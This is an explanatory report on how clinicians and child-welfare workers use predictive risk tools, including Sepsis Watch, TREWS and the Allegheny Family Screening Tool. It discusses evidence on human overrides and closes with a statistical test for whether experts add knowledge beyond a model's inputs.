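The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and clinical fellows. At 21 patients a day, that is roughly one hour for each patient flagged in the first year. The staff time per patient falls the longer the system runs, and Duke has reused the infrastructure for other models, but a hospital without its own data scientists might have to spend more.

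### Trust and gaps in information

The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did. They found it more accurate than the scores they had used before, and the project team sent them data on its success. One physician complained of getting a call from Sepsis Watch an hour after every order for blood cultures. As with the first Epic model, the doctor's own suspicion had probably raised the score. Duke's developers had included clinicians' actions among the inputs because doing so improved accuracy. Another physician had at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

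Several physicians thought the tool would be more useful to junior doctors or to hospitals with fewer resources, because emergency doctors at Duke thought about sepsis all the time. In Royer's account, however, managers saw the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis, while its physicians did not consider sepsis a priority. Both groups of physicians may have been explaining why they disliked the calls. Some physicians responded more constructively by asking for evidence, such as cases of sepsis that they had missed and the system had caught.

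Information also got lost on the way to the bedside. The nurse called the attending physician, who then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse. When an ordered treatment had not been given, the rapid response nurse at first called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team changed this so that she called the bedside nurse directly, and stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. It was harder to remove the delay that arose when nurses felt unsure about a high score. They often waited for more results before phoning, which used up some of the early warning the model was meant to provide.

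The interviews probably make the project look somewhat better than it was, since participants volunteered and four of the 15 had helped develop the system. They also cannot show whether patients benefited. Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that care had improved dramatically, but the two researchers wondered whether the nurses' calls had kept sepsis on doctors' minds regardless of what the model predicted. One physician told Sandhu that constantly expecting the next call made them more vigilant. Duke planned to compare outcomes before and after the launch, but that would not separate the model's effect from the effect of the calls. A better test would have the same nurses call about patients chosen by a simple checklist and compare the results.

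### TREWS: alerts for the treating clinicians

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis system developed by Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, sends its alerts directly to the doctors and nurses treating the patient, without another nurse in between. A doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more results arrive, and can order treatment from the same page. The page also lists the measurements the model used and puts a star beside the most important.

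Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. All of them preferred TREWS to the old alert, which had kept telling doctors to repeat a lactate test even after they had ruled out sepsis. They described TREWS as a second pair of eyes and used it to decide whom to see next, but said they also learned things at the bedside that it could not detect. Some wrongly believed that it only checked measurements against fixed limits, but still used it. The clinicians had learned how far to rely on TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, listening to colleagues and questioning the project team.

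At the clinicians' request, the developers had changed TREWS so that it raises an alert only after a sign of organ trouble appears. This gives up some warning time, but a doctor who goes to the bedside then has something to confirm. Nurses at Duke who held back a call until more results came in were making a similar trade, though no one had decided that they should.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians evaluated 89% of them. According to Henry and colleagues, most other systems get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700. Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, reports that a later review of the records found 9,805 cases, of which TREWS had flagged 82%, or about 8,000. If each alert concerned a different patient,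 the positive predictive value by the review's criteria was about 25%. The clinicians' count may be higher because they recognised cases that those criteria missed, or because the alerts made them readier to diagnose sepsis.

Smith reports that Kathleen Blake of the American Medical Association attributes the high response rate to the list of reasons on the page. The interviews give this little support. Clinicians rarely had time to explore such features and did not think understanding a particular score would change their decision. The later alerts, the higher accuracy and the contact with the project team are explanations at least as plausible. All three could also reflect the developers' close involvement, which other hospitals might not be able to count on.

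### Prompt answers and lower mortality

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Doctors also ordered the first antibiotic nearly two hours sooner for patients with promptly confirmed alerts.

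The comparison group was patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, confirmed late or never answered. A doctor who dismisses an alert does not think the patient has sepsis, and so will order antibiotics later. Confirming an alert and ordering treatment both follow from recognising sepsis, so the gap in treatment times does not show that the alert caused the recognition.

The difference in mortality could also have other causes. In the invented example below, alerts have no effect on survival. Patients are more likely to die on busy shifts because everything takes longer, and staff are also slower to answer alerts on those shifts.

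| Shift | Patients with sepsis | Mortality | Answered promptly | Deaths among these | Not answered promptly | Deaths among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 600 | 10% | 480 | 48 | 120 | 12 |
| Busy | 400 | 20% | 120 | 24 | 280 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 600 | 72 (12%) | 400 | 68 (17%) |

Answering alerts promptly appears to lower mortality by 5 percentage points, although it has no effect. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove this difference, because it comes from the staff's workload. Unusual symptoms could create a similar bias if patients who have them are harder to diagnose and more likely to die. If doctors respond first to alerts for the patients who look sickest, the bias could instead hide part of a real benefit.

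The study is therefore good evidence that prompt confirmation of alerts is associated with better survival, but it cannot establish how many lives TREWS saved. To find out, researchers could introduce the system at hospitals in random order and compare all patients with sepsis before and after, including those whose alerts nobody answered.

### Routines for questioning a tool

Radiologists also have to decide what to do with an AI result that comes without an explanation. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. In all three areas, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first opinions, which made the radiologists less certain.

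Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently used the tool's results in their final judgements. They had developed routines for comparing its result with their own reading and investigating why the two differed. The other two groups had no such routines, and the tools contributed little to their decisions. Because the study followed how radiologists reached their judgements, it shows greater use of the tool but does not prove that diagnoses were more often correct. The three tasks also differ, and a disagreement about a spot on a lung scan may simply be easier to investigate than one about the age of a whole hand.

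The nurses at Duke had a similar routine of checking the record before each call. Both routines took time that staff had to find during the working day. A hospital that counts only the minutes needed to read an alert will underestimate the staff it needs.

### The Duke model at four other emergency departments

Nurses play a part in Sepsis Watch at Duke, but its model also performed well elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.943 at Duke in a test on patients from a later period than the training data.

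This is strong evidence that a model can stay accurate at other sites without the local knowledge of the people who first used it. The result was not guaranteed, since the first version of Epic's model had done much worse outside the hospitals where Epic built it. Part of the accuracy may come from clinicians' orders, because doctors everywhere tend to order cultures when they suspect an infection.

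Valan and colleagues tested only the model's predictions, so their results do not show whether nurses at Summa could get emergency doctors to answer the phone, or whether the hospitals would need such nurses at all. The results do suggest that somebody would have to sort the alerts. A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, was between 0.177 and 0.252. This is roughly the average PPV across all possible thresholds, so false alerts would still be common at most useful thresholds.

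### A hospital chatbot that lost its data

Sometimes nobody is assigned to keep the tool supplied with information. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot at a hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. The chatbot raised no alerts. Staff used it on their phones to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines. In an emergency department pilot, it cut the time needed to find out who was on duty from two or three minutes to five or ten seconds.

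The hospital-wide version, launched in December 2023, had 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. Senior physicians got them first, but many had office computers and didn't need the chatbot. The project team then gave licences to junior doctors and nurses, who were always on the move, and use rose fourfold. Almost any junior doctor could have told the team at the start who would use the chatbot, so this is a plausible case of lost knowledge, though Yeow and colleagues do not report that anyone told them.

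The project failed despite the team's correction. Staff in each department had to upload and update its information on top of their usual work, with no obvious benefit to themselves. The agency that ran the hospital's computer systems then required approval for every upload, and updates fell behind. In 2024 the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, so the chatbot lost its most popular content. Meanwhile, some departments had started using a shared folder system that did much the same job. The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025.

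Infrastructure and data rules explain most of this failure, and better consultation with doctors and nurses would probably not have prevented it. The problem of unpaid updating also applies to alert systems. Duke's phone list, for example, was useful only while someone kept it current.

### Who answers, who may decline and who pays

A hospital has three main choices of who receives an alert first.

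| First recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse elsewhere in the hospital, as at Duke | Filters out some false alerts and becomes expert at judging them | Has not seen the patient, and must interrupt a doctor to get anything done |
| Treating doctor, as with TREWS | Can examine the patient and order treatment at once | Spends time on every false alert |
| Bedside nurse | Can check on the patient immediately | Has other patients and must still persuade a doctor |

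No study has compared these arrangements using the same model. A separate nurse makes most sense when many alerts are false or when doctors have learned from earlier alerts to ignore new ones. If alerts are fairly accurate and the patient already has visible symptoms, sending alerts to the treating doctor saves a step.

The hospital also has to decide who may decline to act on an alert. Duke's doctors could reject any recommendation, while the nurses at first had to phone even about patients whose treatment had already started. Letting the nurses decide when to skip a pointless call saved time for both. The rules should also cover unanswered alerts. Staff never evaluated 11% of TREWS alerts. A hospital can name a second person to contact when nobody answers within a set time. Without clear rules, staff may treat a flag as an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes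 a sepsis flag that appeared while a nurse in Nevada was still listening to the ambulance crew's report. In response, the charge nurse told him to take the patient to a room immediately.

If each of Duke's 21 patients a day needed ten minutes of reading and a five-minute call to a doctor, the nurse would spend over five hours a day on Sepsis Watch and the doctors would spend almost two. Duke's nurses fitted this work in alongside their other duties. Some of them welcomed it, and one preferred it to the physical work on the unit. But a hospital that is already short of nurses may have to take the hours from patient care. According to the AI Incident Database, members of the New York State Nurses Association told city councillors that large private hospitals were spending on AI projects while their units remained understaffed.

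Managers can easily overlook this work because a good call leaves little record. Sendak lists the measures in Duke's weekly reports: the number of patients, how long they stayed on the first list and whether staff completed the treatment steps. None tracked calls, failed attempts to reach a doctor or time spent reading records. The paper form that the nurses used alongside the tablet was another sign that this work was being overlooked. The developers sensibly added some of what the nurses needed, such as longer comments, to the app and did not try to abolish the form.

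A hospital can look for the same signs by logging unanswered calls for a few weeks and asking nurses what they do that the written workflow omits. It can also compare shifts. If doctors respond much faster when one nurse is on duty, she may know something about making the calls that her colleagues could learn. The hospital should then give her paid time to teach them before she leaves.

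## Letting practitioners overrule a risk score

Doctors at Duke could reject any recommendation from Sepsis Watch. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can also override their model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, but for the highest scores a supervisor has to approve the override and write down the reasons. The county has used the tool since August 2016, and many researchers have studied it, so there is more evidence than usual on whether overrides help.

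### From the phone call to the decision

When a teacher, relative or neighbour phones a hotline with a concern about a child, a call screener takes down the details and looks up the family in the county's linked records, which cover earlier child protection reports, arrests and other contact with public services. Handling a call and completing the report takes a screener 25 to 35 minutes on average (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so staff can choose only whether to investigate the remaining reports, most of which concern neglect. If they "screen in" a report, an investigator visits the family. If they screen it out, usually nobody does.

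The screener then runs the tool, which gives the report a score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. If the report names several children, the screen shows the highest of their scores. The first version, which the county used until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.

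A placement score of 18 or more makes investigation the default. Between August 2016 and May 2018, this applied to 29.3% of the children in reports where staff had a choice (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). The screener makes a recommendation, but the supervisor decides, and only the supervisor can override the default. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as one part of a broader judgement of risk that staff still make.

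Screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, whereas the tool predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care within two years. A 15-year-old who skips school may have a long family history and a high score without being in any danger at home. The designers wanted the prediction to add a longer-term view of risk, which screeners tend to neglect, but many screeners did not know how to combine it with their own judgement. Foster care placement also depends on the agency's own decisions. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement is bound to raise the risk of removal, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

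### What screeners know about a family

That remark comes from *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), for which Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in the county. The screeners paid close attention to who was calling and why. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes file repeated reports against each other, which staff call "retaliation reports". Earlier reports raise the score, so a child who is in no danger can get a high one.

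In another case, a father's record seemed to have raised the score, but staff overrode it because the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. A different parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for ten years. Staff also overrode scores that seemed too low. They investigated one low-scoring family because the caller had described a visiting relative who might be a danger to the child.

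Much of this knowledge is not tacit. Jails keep lists of their inmates, and a form could ask whether the caller is in a custody dispute with the parent. In 2018 the county added broad categories of allegation to the model's inputs because workers wanted the score to reflect what the caller had reported. Whether an angry parent on the phone is exaggerating or afraid is harder to capture on a form, and the ability to tell is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

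Kawakami and colleagues show that screeners use such knowledge, but they did not follow the children to see whether the screeners' decisions were right. Staff were also partly wrong about the tool. The county told them little about how it worked, because managers feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the scores they wanted. So screeners tried to work it out by guessing scores before running the tool, and sometimes by running it again without a particular relative to see how the score changed. Many concluded that the more people a report names, the higher the score. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lower the score. A supervisor would therefore be wrong to discount a high score because the family has many children.

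Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the default. Nobody had told staff of a limit, but some believed they had exceeded one in certain months. Some also said they had followed high scores against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Another screener had told the researchers that the score never changed their recommendations but, while a researcher watched, switched a recommendation to an investigation after seeing a high score, even though it was below the level that made investigation the default. An agency that wants to know how much its staff rely on a score should therefore do more than ask them.

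The override form had a box for reasons, which the designers intended partly as a way to report faulty scores. Staff said they seldom got a useful reply, that replies tended to explain why the score was right, and that some of them stopped bothering. If their account is accurate, this case comes closer than the earlier ones to passing the test for lost knowledge, because the warning about retaliation reports was specific and the route for passing it on worked badly. But nobody has counted how many families went through a needless investigation as a result, so it is unclear how serious the failure was. The 2018 change to the inputs also shows that the county sometimes listened.

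### Overrides during a software fault

Until February 2019, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs. Typically it read a number from the family's records as zero when the true number was higher. Many scores were still correct, and the wrong ones were usually too low. The screeners did not know about the fault, but the records they looked up themselves were accurate. Researchers later recalculated the scores, so they could see what staff had done when the tool was wrong.

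*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the tool had changed what staff decided, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for other features of the cases and found that staff were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low.

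Staff were therefore not following the score blindly. But "wrong" here means different from the corrected score, so the result shows only that staff partly made up for a broken model. It does not show whether they could improve on a working one.

The screeners may also have compensated for the fault without any tacit knowledge. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards with colleagues who had started later. They found no evidence that the experienced screeners compensated better, as they probably would have if the skill took years to develop. A simpler explanation is that both experienced and newer screeners read the family's file and saw a history that the score did not reflect.

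When reports had the same score and similar facts, senior screeners investigated more of them than newer staff, who followed the score more closely. Child protection agencies lose staff quickly, so overrides may become rarer as people who learned the job without the tool leave, even if the model gets no better.

### Racial gaps under three ways of deciding

Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to its child protection agency involve a Black child. Some researchers have found that workers reduced the racial gap that the tool would have produced on its own. Others have found that using the tool reduced the gap in workers' decisions. Both findings can be true because the first uses the tool alone as its baseline, and the second uses workers without the tool.

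Using data from the tool's first two years, Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the agency had followed the score automatically, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. When workers made the decisions with the score in front of them, the gap was 9 points. The researchers' own summary, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), gives slightly different figures for the score alone, with 68% of Black children and 50% of white children investigated, a gap of 18 points.

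A 2019 evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, commissioned by the county, compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, it found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates but may have widened the gap in accuracy. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) made a similar comparison with data from 2010 to 2020. It found that the gap between reports involving Black and white children was 11 points before the tool, and that the tool cut it by 3.3 points. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool and so has an interest in the result, but Cheng and colleagues also found a somewhat smaller gap than in the years before the score.

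The gap was about 11 points before workers had the score, 8 or 9 when they had it, and 20 for the score alone. These figures are only roughly comparable because one team counted children and the other counted reports, and they covered different years. The figure for the score alone is also hypothetical and would change with the threshold.

A score could reduce the workers' racial gap even if its own gap is larger, as the invented example below shows. In it, 40 of every 100 Black families in the reports have high scores, compared with 20 of every 100 white families.

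| Who decides | High-scoring Black families investigated | High-scoring white families investigated | Other families investigated | All Black families | All white families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score | 70% | 50% | 35% | 49% | 38% | 11 points |
| Workers with the score | 75% | 75% | 35% | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
| Score alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

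In this example, workers treat high-scoring families differently by race before the score is introduced. The default to investigate removes that difference, which narrows the overall gap. Following the score alone also treats families with the same score alike, but decisions then depend only on the score, and more Black families have high scores. Consistent with this example, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 6 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children with the same score. The gap later narrowed mostly among high-scoring reports.

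A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the children in one group may be in more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which was 8.8 to 10.5 points before the tool was introduced. They found that the tool reduced this gap too, and that missed cases and needless investigations both became less common for Black and white children. They identified missed cases and needless investigations by whether the agency later removed the child. Because the agency itself makes that decision, an outcome from outside the agency would be more convincing.

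### Team meetings in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a similar tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Teams of caseworkers there discuss each report and form a view before they look at the score, and no score requires them to take a particular action.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in which child welfare teams discussed 207 reports, for about 12 minutes each on average. Some teams had access to the risk score. When the score matched their view, the caseworkers said so and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless.

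When a score clearly conflicted with a team's judgment, the team usually looked for a reason to discount it. For example, one team decided not to investigate a neglect report with a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider whether a child's cuts might come from abuse. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already looking into an earlier report about the same child. There was no significant association between scores and decisions.

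The caseworkers may have been right to ignore the score, because it didn't account for the current allegation. But some of their reasoning was poor. They discussed the number from 1 to 20 and ignored the probability displayed beside it. A 12 does not mean an even chance of placement, though it sounds neutral on that scale. In a similar tool elsewhere in Colorado, a 15 meant a 14% chance and a 20 meant 48%. Some Douglas County caseworkers also assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model didn't use those records.

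The transcripts contain no case of a caseworker questioning a score that agreed with the team. If people accept a score only when it supports what they already think, the score can make them more confident but can't correct them. The recordings were made soon after the launch, when staff had received three hours of training, so their habits may have changed since.

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the trial's results in 2025, in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. Chance determined which teams could see the score on a given day. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to investigate low-risk ones, which is consistent with the two changed decisions in the transcripts. Their discussions were also slightly shorter. The trial could not show whether children were better off, partly because the pandemic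 disrupted it. Also, a family reported more than once could go first to a team without the score and later to a team with it, which blurred the difference between the two groups.

### A field experiment with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this second problem in a trial in another Colorado county. They assigned households at random, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For households in the treatment group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, based almost entirely on the family's history, but was free to ignore it. The teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

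The researchers measured the effects with statewide hospital records, which are a better test than foster care placements or repeat reports because the agency does not decide who goes to hospital. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, a result that just met the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the formula for combining them, which weakens the result a little. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals.

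The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They were not following the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and seeing it made them no more likely to visit high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. When the team had the score, the children it decided not to visit also had fewer worrying hospital visits later, though the evidence for this is weaker.

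Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. The meeting notes give this some support, since teams with the score were slightly more likely to mention siblings, custody and changes over time. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those that took longest to discuss. But the effects on the notes are small, and seeing a score may simply have reminded the teams to think about family history, whatever the number was. Similarly, the nurses' calls at Duke may have helped regardless of what the model predicted.

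The trial also gives some evidence about defaults like Allegheny County's. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was far above average when the team could not see the score, but only slightly above average when it could. A rule requiring an investigation at that score would therefore have caught few additional children in danger, although this comparison rests on small numbers.

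Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a different result in Northampton County. In a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals, they gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual records. Supervisors did respond to high scores. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The change appears to have helped, though part of the fall in reports might be because children in foster care are no longer in the home that people were reporting.

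### The case against overrides

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that experts should usually leave predictions to a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical rule, on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. The rule did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

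There are good reasons to expect this. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, but a person's answer may depend on the last case they saw or on one vivid detail. Experts also often don't learn whether their predictions came true. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners in Allegheny County did not find out what happened to the families after they made their recommendations.

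Meehl accepted that an expert sometimes knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should override it. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula make more bad exceptions than good ones, and would usually do better to follow it every time. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the available information included an interview. This is a problem for call screeners, because much of the information they have and the model lacks comes from talking to people.

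The best recent evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Measuring the judges' accuracy is difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. To address this, the researchers used the fact that defendants are assigned to stricter or more lenient judges roughly at random.

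One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 families with a high risk score include a child who will come to harm. If a supervisor overrides the score for 25 of these families at random, about five of the 25 will include such a child. A supervisor with useful knowledge would override the score for fewer than five such families, and one who misjudges families might do so for more.

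The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events. So knowledge missing from the data can improve decisions, but most judges who could override the algorithm did not use that power well.

### How far the case applies to child protection

None of the child protection studies refutes Meehl. Kawakami and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the study of the software fault compared staff with a broken formula. Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny score predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with a score would do better than the score alone, but the county never tried using the score alone. Under assumptions that favoured the score, their estimate of its results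 was statistically indistinguishable from the teams' results.

Defenders of overrides can fairly object that screeners should not be judged on foster care placement, because they are not trying to predict it. That does not show that screeners are good at judging present safety. Defenders can also point to information that the model lacks. Meehl would answer that the county should record that information and add it to the formula, as it did with the type of allegation. This works for anything that comes up often enough, such as custody disputes, but not for rare cases that nobody thought to put on the form, such as the broken leg.

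A stronger argument for discretion is that a risk score does not measure how much a visit would help. A child may have a score of 20 because the agency already knows the family well and has a caseworker visiting. Another investigation might do little for that child and more for one with a score of 8 whose mother has just stopped taking her medication. Grimon and Mills think the Colorado teams were making choices of this kind, which would explain how they improved without shifting towards children with high scores. A formula could in principle predict the benefit of a visit instead, but developers would need data on how similar families fare with and without one.

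Agencies also can't legally base the decision on these scores alone. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. They should not investigate a report that doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, however high the score. Agencies therefore have to give staff some power to override the score and decide what conditions to attach to it.

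### Rules for overriding

An agency can combine any of the following.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Staff can quickly act on anything they know | Nobody notices bad overrides |
| Override with written reasons | Leaves a record that others can check | Staff may follow the score to avoid the paperwork |
| Second reader | Can catch one person's mistake | Takes time, and the reader may just go along with the score or the first opinion |
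| Feedback on results | Can show which overrides were right | Slow, and results are hard to get for families whom nobody visited |

No study has compared these rules using the same tool. Free override worked reasonably well in Grimon and Mills's trial, but a team made each decision, so colleagues could challenge a weak argument. The result may not carry over to a screener working alone.

Written reasons are worth the effort only if someone uses them. Choosing from a short list of common reasons, such as "caller is in a custody dispute" or "this relative no longer sees the child", would take staff less time than writing an explanation and would let analysts check each reason separately. Suppose staff override some children's scores because of a custody dispute. If those children are much safer than others with the same score, the developers should add custody disputes to the model's inputs.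 If they are no safer, the agency should tell the staff. The agency should also ask for reasons in some cases where staff investigate despite a low score. If only the decision not to investigate requires an explanation, a busy supervisor has a reason to send an investigator to a family that does not need one.

Allegheny County's supervisors already give a second opinion, but it is not independent because they see both the screener's recommendation and the score. For a sample of overrides, the agency could have another supervisor read the report without seeing the recommendation or the score. This would show how often two experienced people agree about the same family. If they seldom agree, the agency has less reason to trust either of them over the score.

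The feedback rule addresses Meehl's criticism most directly. The monthly meetings in Allegheny County used counts of overrides, which measure how often staff agreed with the tool but not how often they were right. A better report would show what later happened to the children, including those in families whom staff decided not to visit, and would use hospital records where the law allows it. To make this possible, screeners should write down their own judgement before they see the score, which would also let analysts test whether that judgement adds anything to the model's prediction.

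Results for one person will be unreliable for a long time. Suppose a supervisor overrides 50 high scores in a year, and 10% of children with such scores normally go to hospital with an injury. If the overrides are no better than random, about five of the 50 children will go to hospital with an injury, but chance could easily produce any number from one to nine. An agency should therefore look first at results for the whole office and for each type of reason for overriding. The bail study suggests that a few people are much better at overriding than their colleagues, but at this rate an agency would need several years of records to identify them.

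## Measuring when to leave a case to the practitioner

Overrides, like those in Allegheny County, let practitioners correct a model after it has scored a case. A hospital or agency can also choose in advance which cases to give to a person and let the model decide the rest. This makes sense only if practitioners do better than the model on some cases and the organisation can tell which ones. A doctor who is less accurate than a model overall may still notice things missing from the model's data, so comparing average accuracy is not enough to show whether these conditions hold.

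### The swap test

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistical test for such knowledge. Suppose two patients have identical entries in every field a model uses. A doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need treatment. No model limited to those fields could have told the two apart. She may have been lucky, but if doctors get such pairs right far more often than wrong, they must be using some other information.

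The null hypothesis, which the analyst tries to reject, is that the experts add nothing:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

X stands for the recorded features, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's prediction. The formula means that among cases with the same features, the expert's prediction is statistically independent of the outcome. If so, exchanging the predictions within a matched pair should not make them fit the outcomes any worse on average. The analyst therefore takes these steps:

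1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, exchange the two predictions, leaving the features and outcomes alone.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out the share of shuffled versions with fewer errors than the real one, counting ties as half.

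The p-value is roughly this share, and with 1,000 shuffles it cannot go below about 0.001. A small p-value means experts with no extra knowledge would rarely have done this well.

### Emergency doctors and internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for features such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

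| Rule for admission | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than either rule based on the score. But when the researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients on all nine of the score's inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. A swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, a swap would have been equally likely to add or remove errors in each of the 44 pairs where it mattered. The chance of it adding errors in at least 42 of them would then be less than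 one in ten billion. A small sample could easily have missed this, since the p-value with 100 pairs was 0.061.

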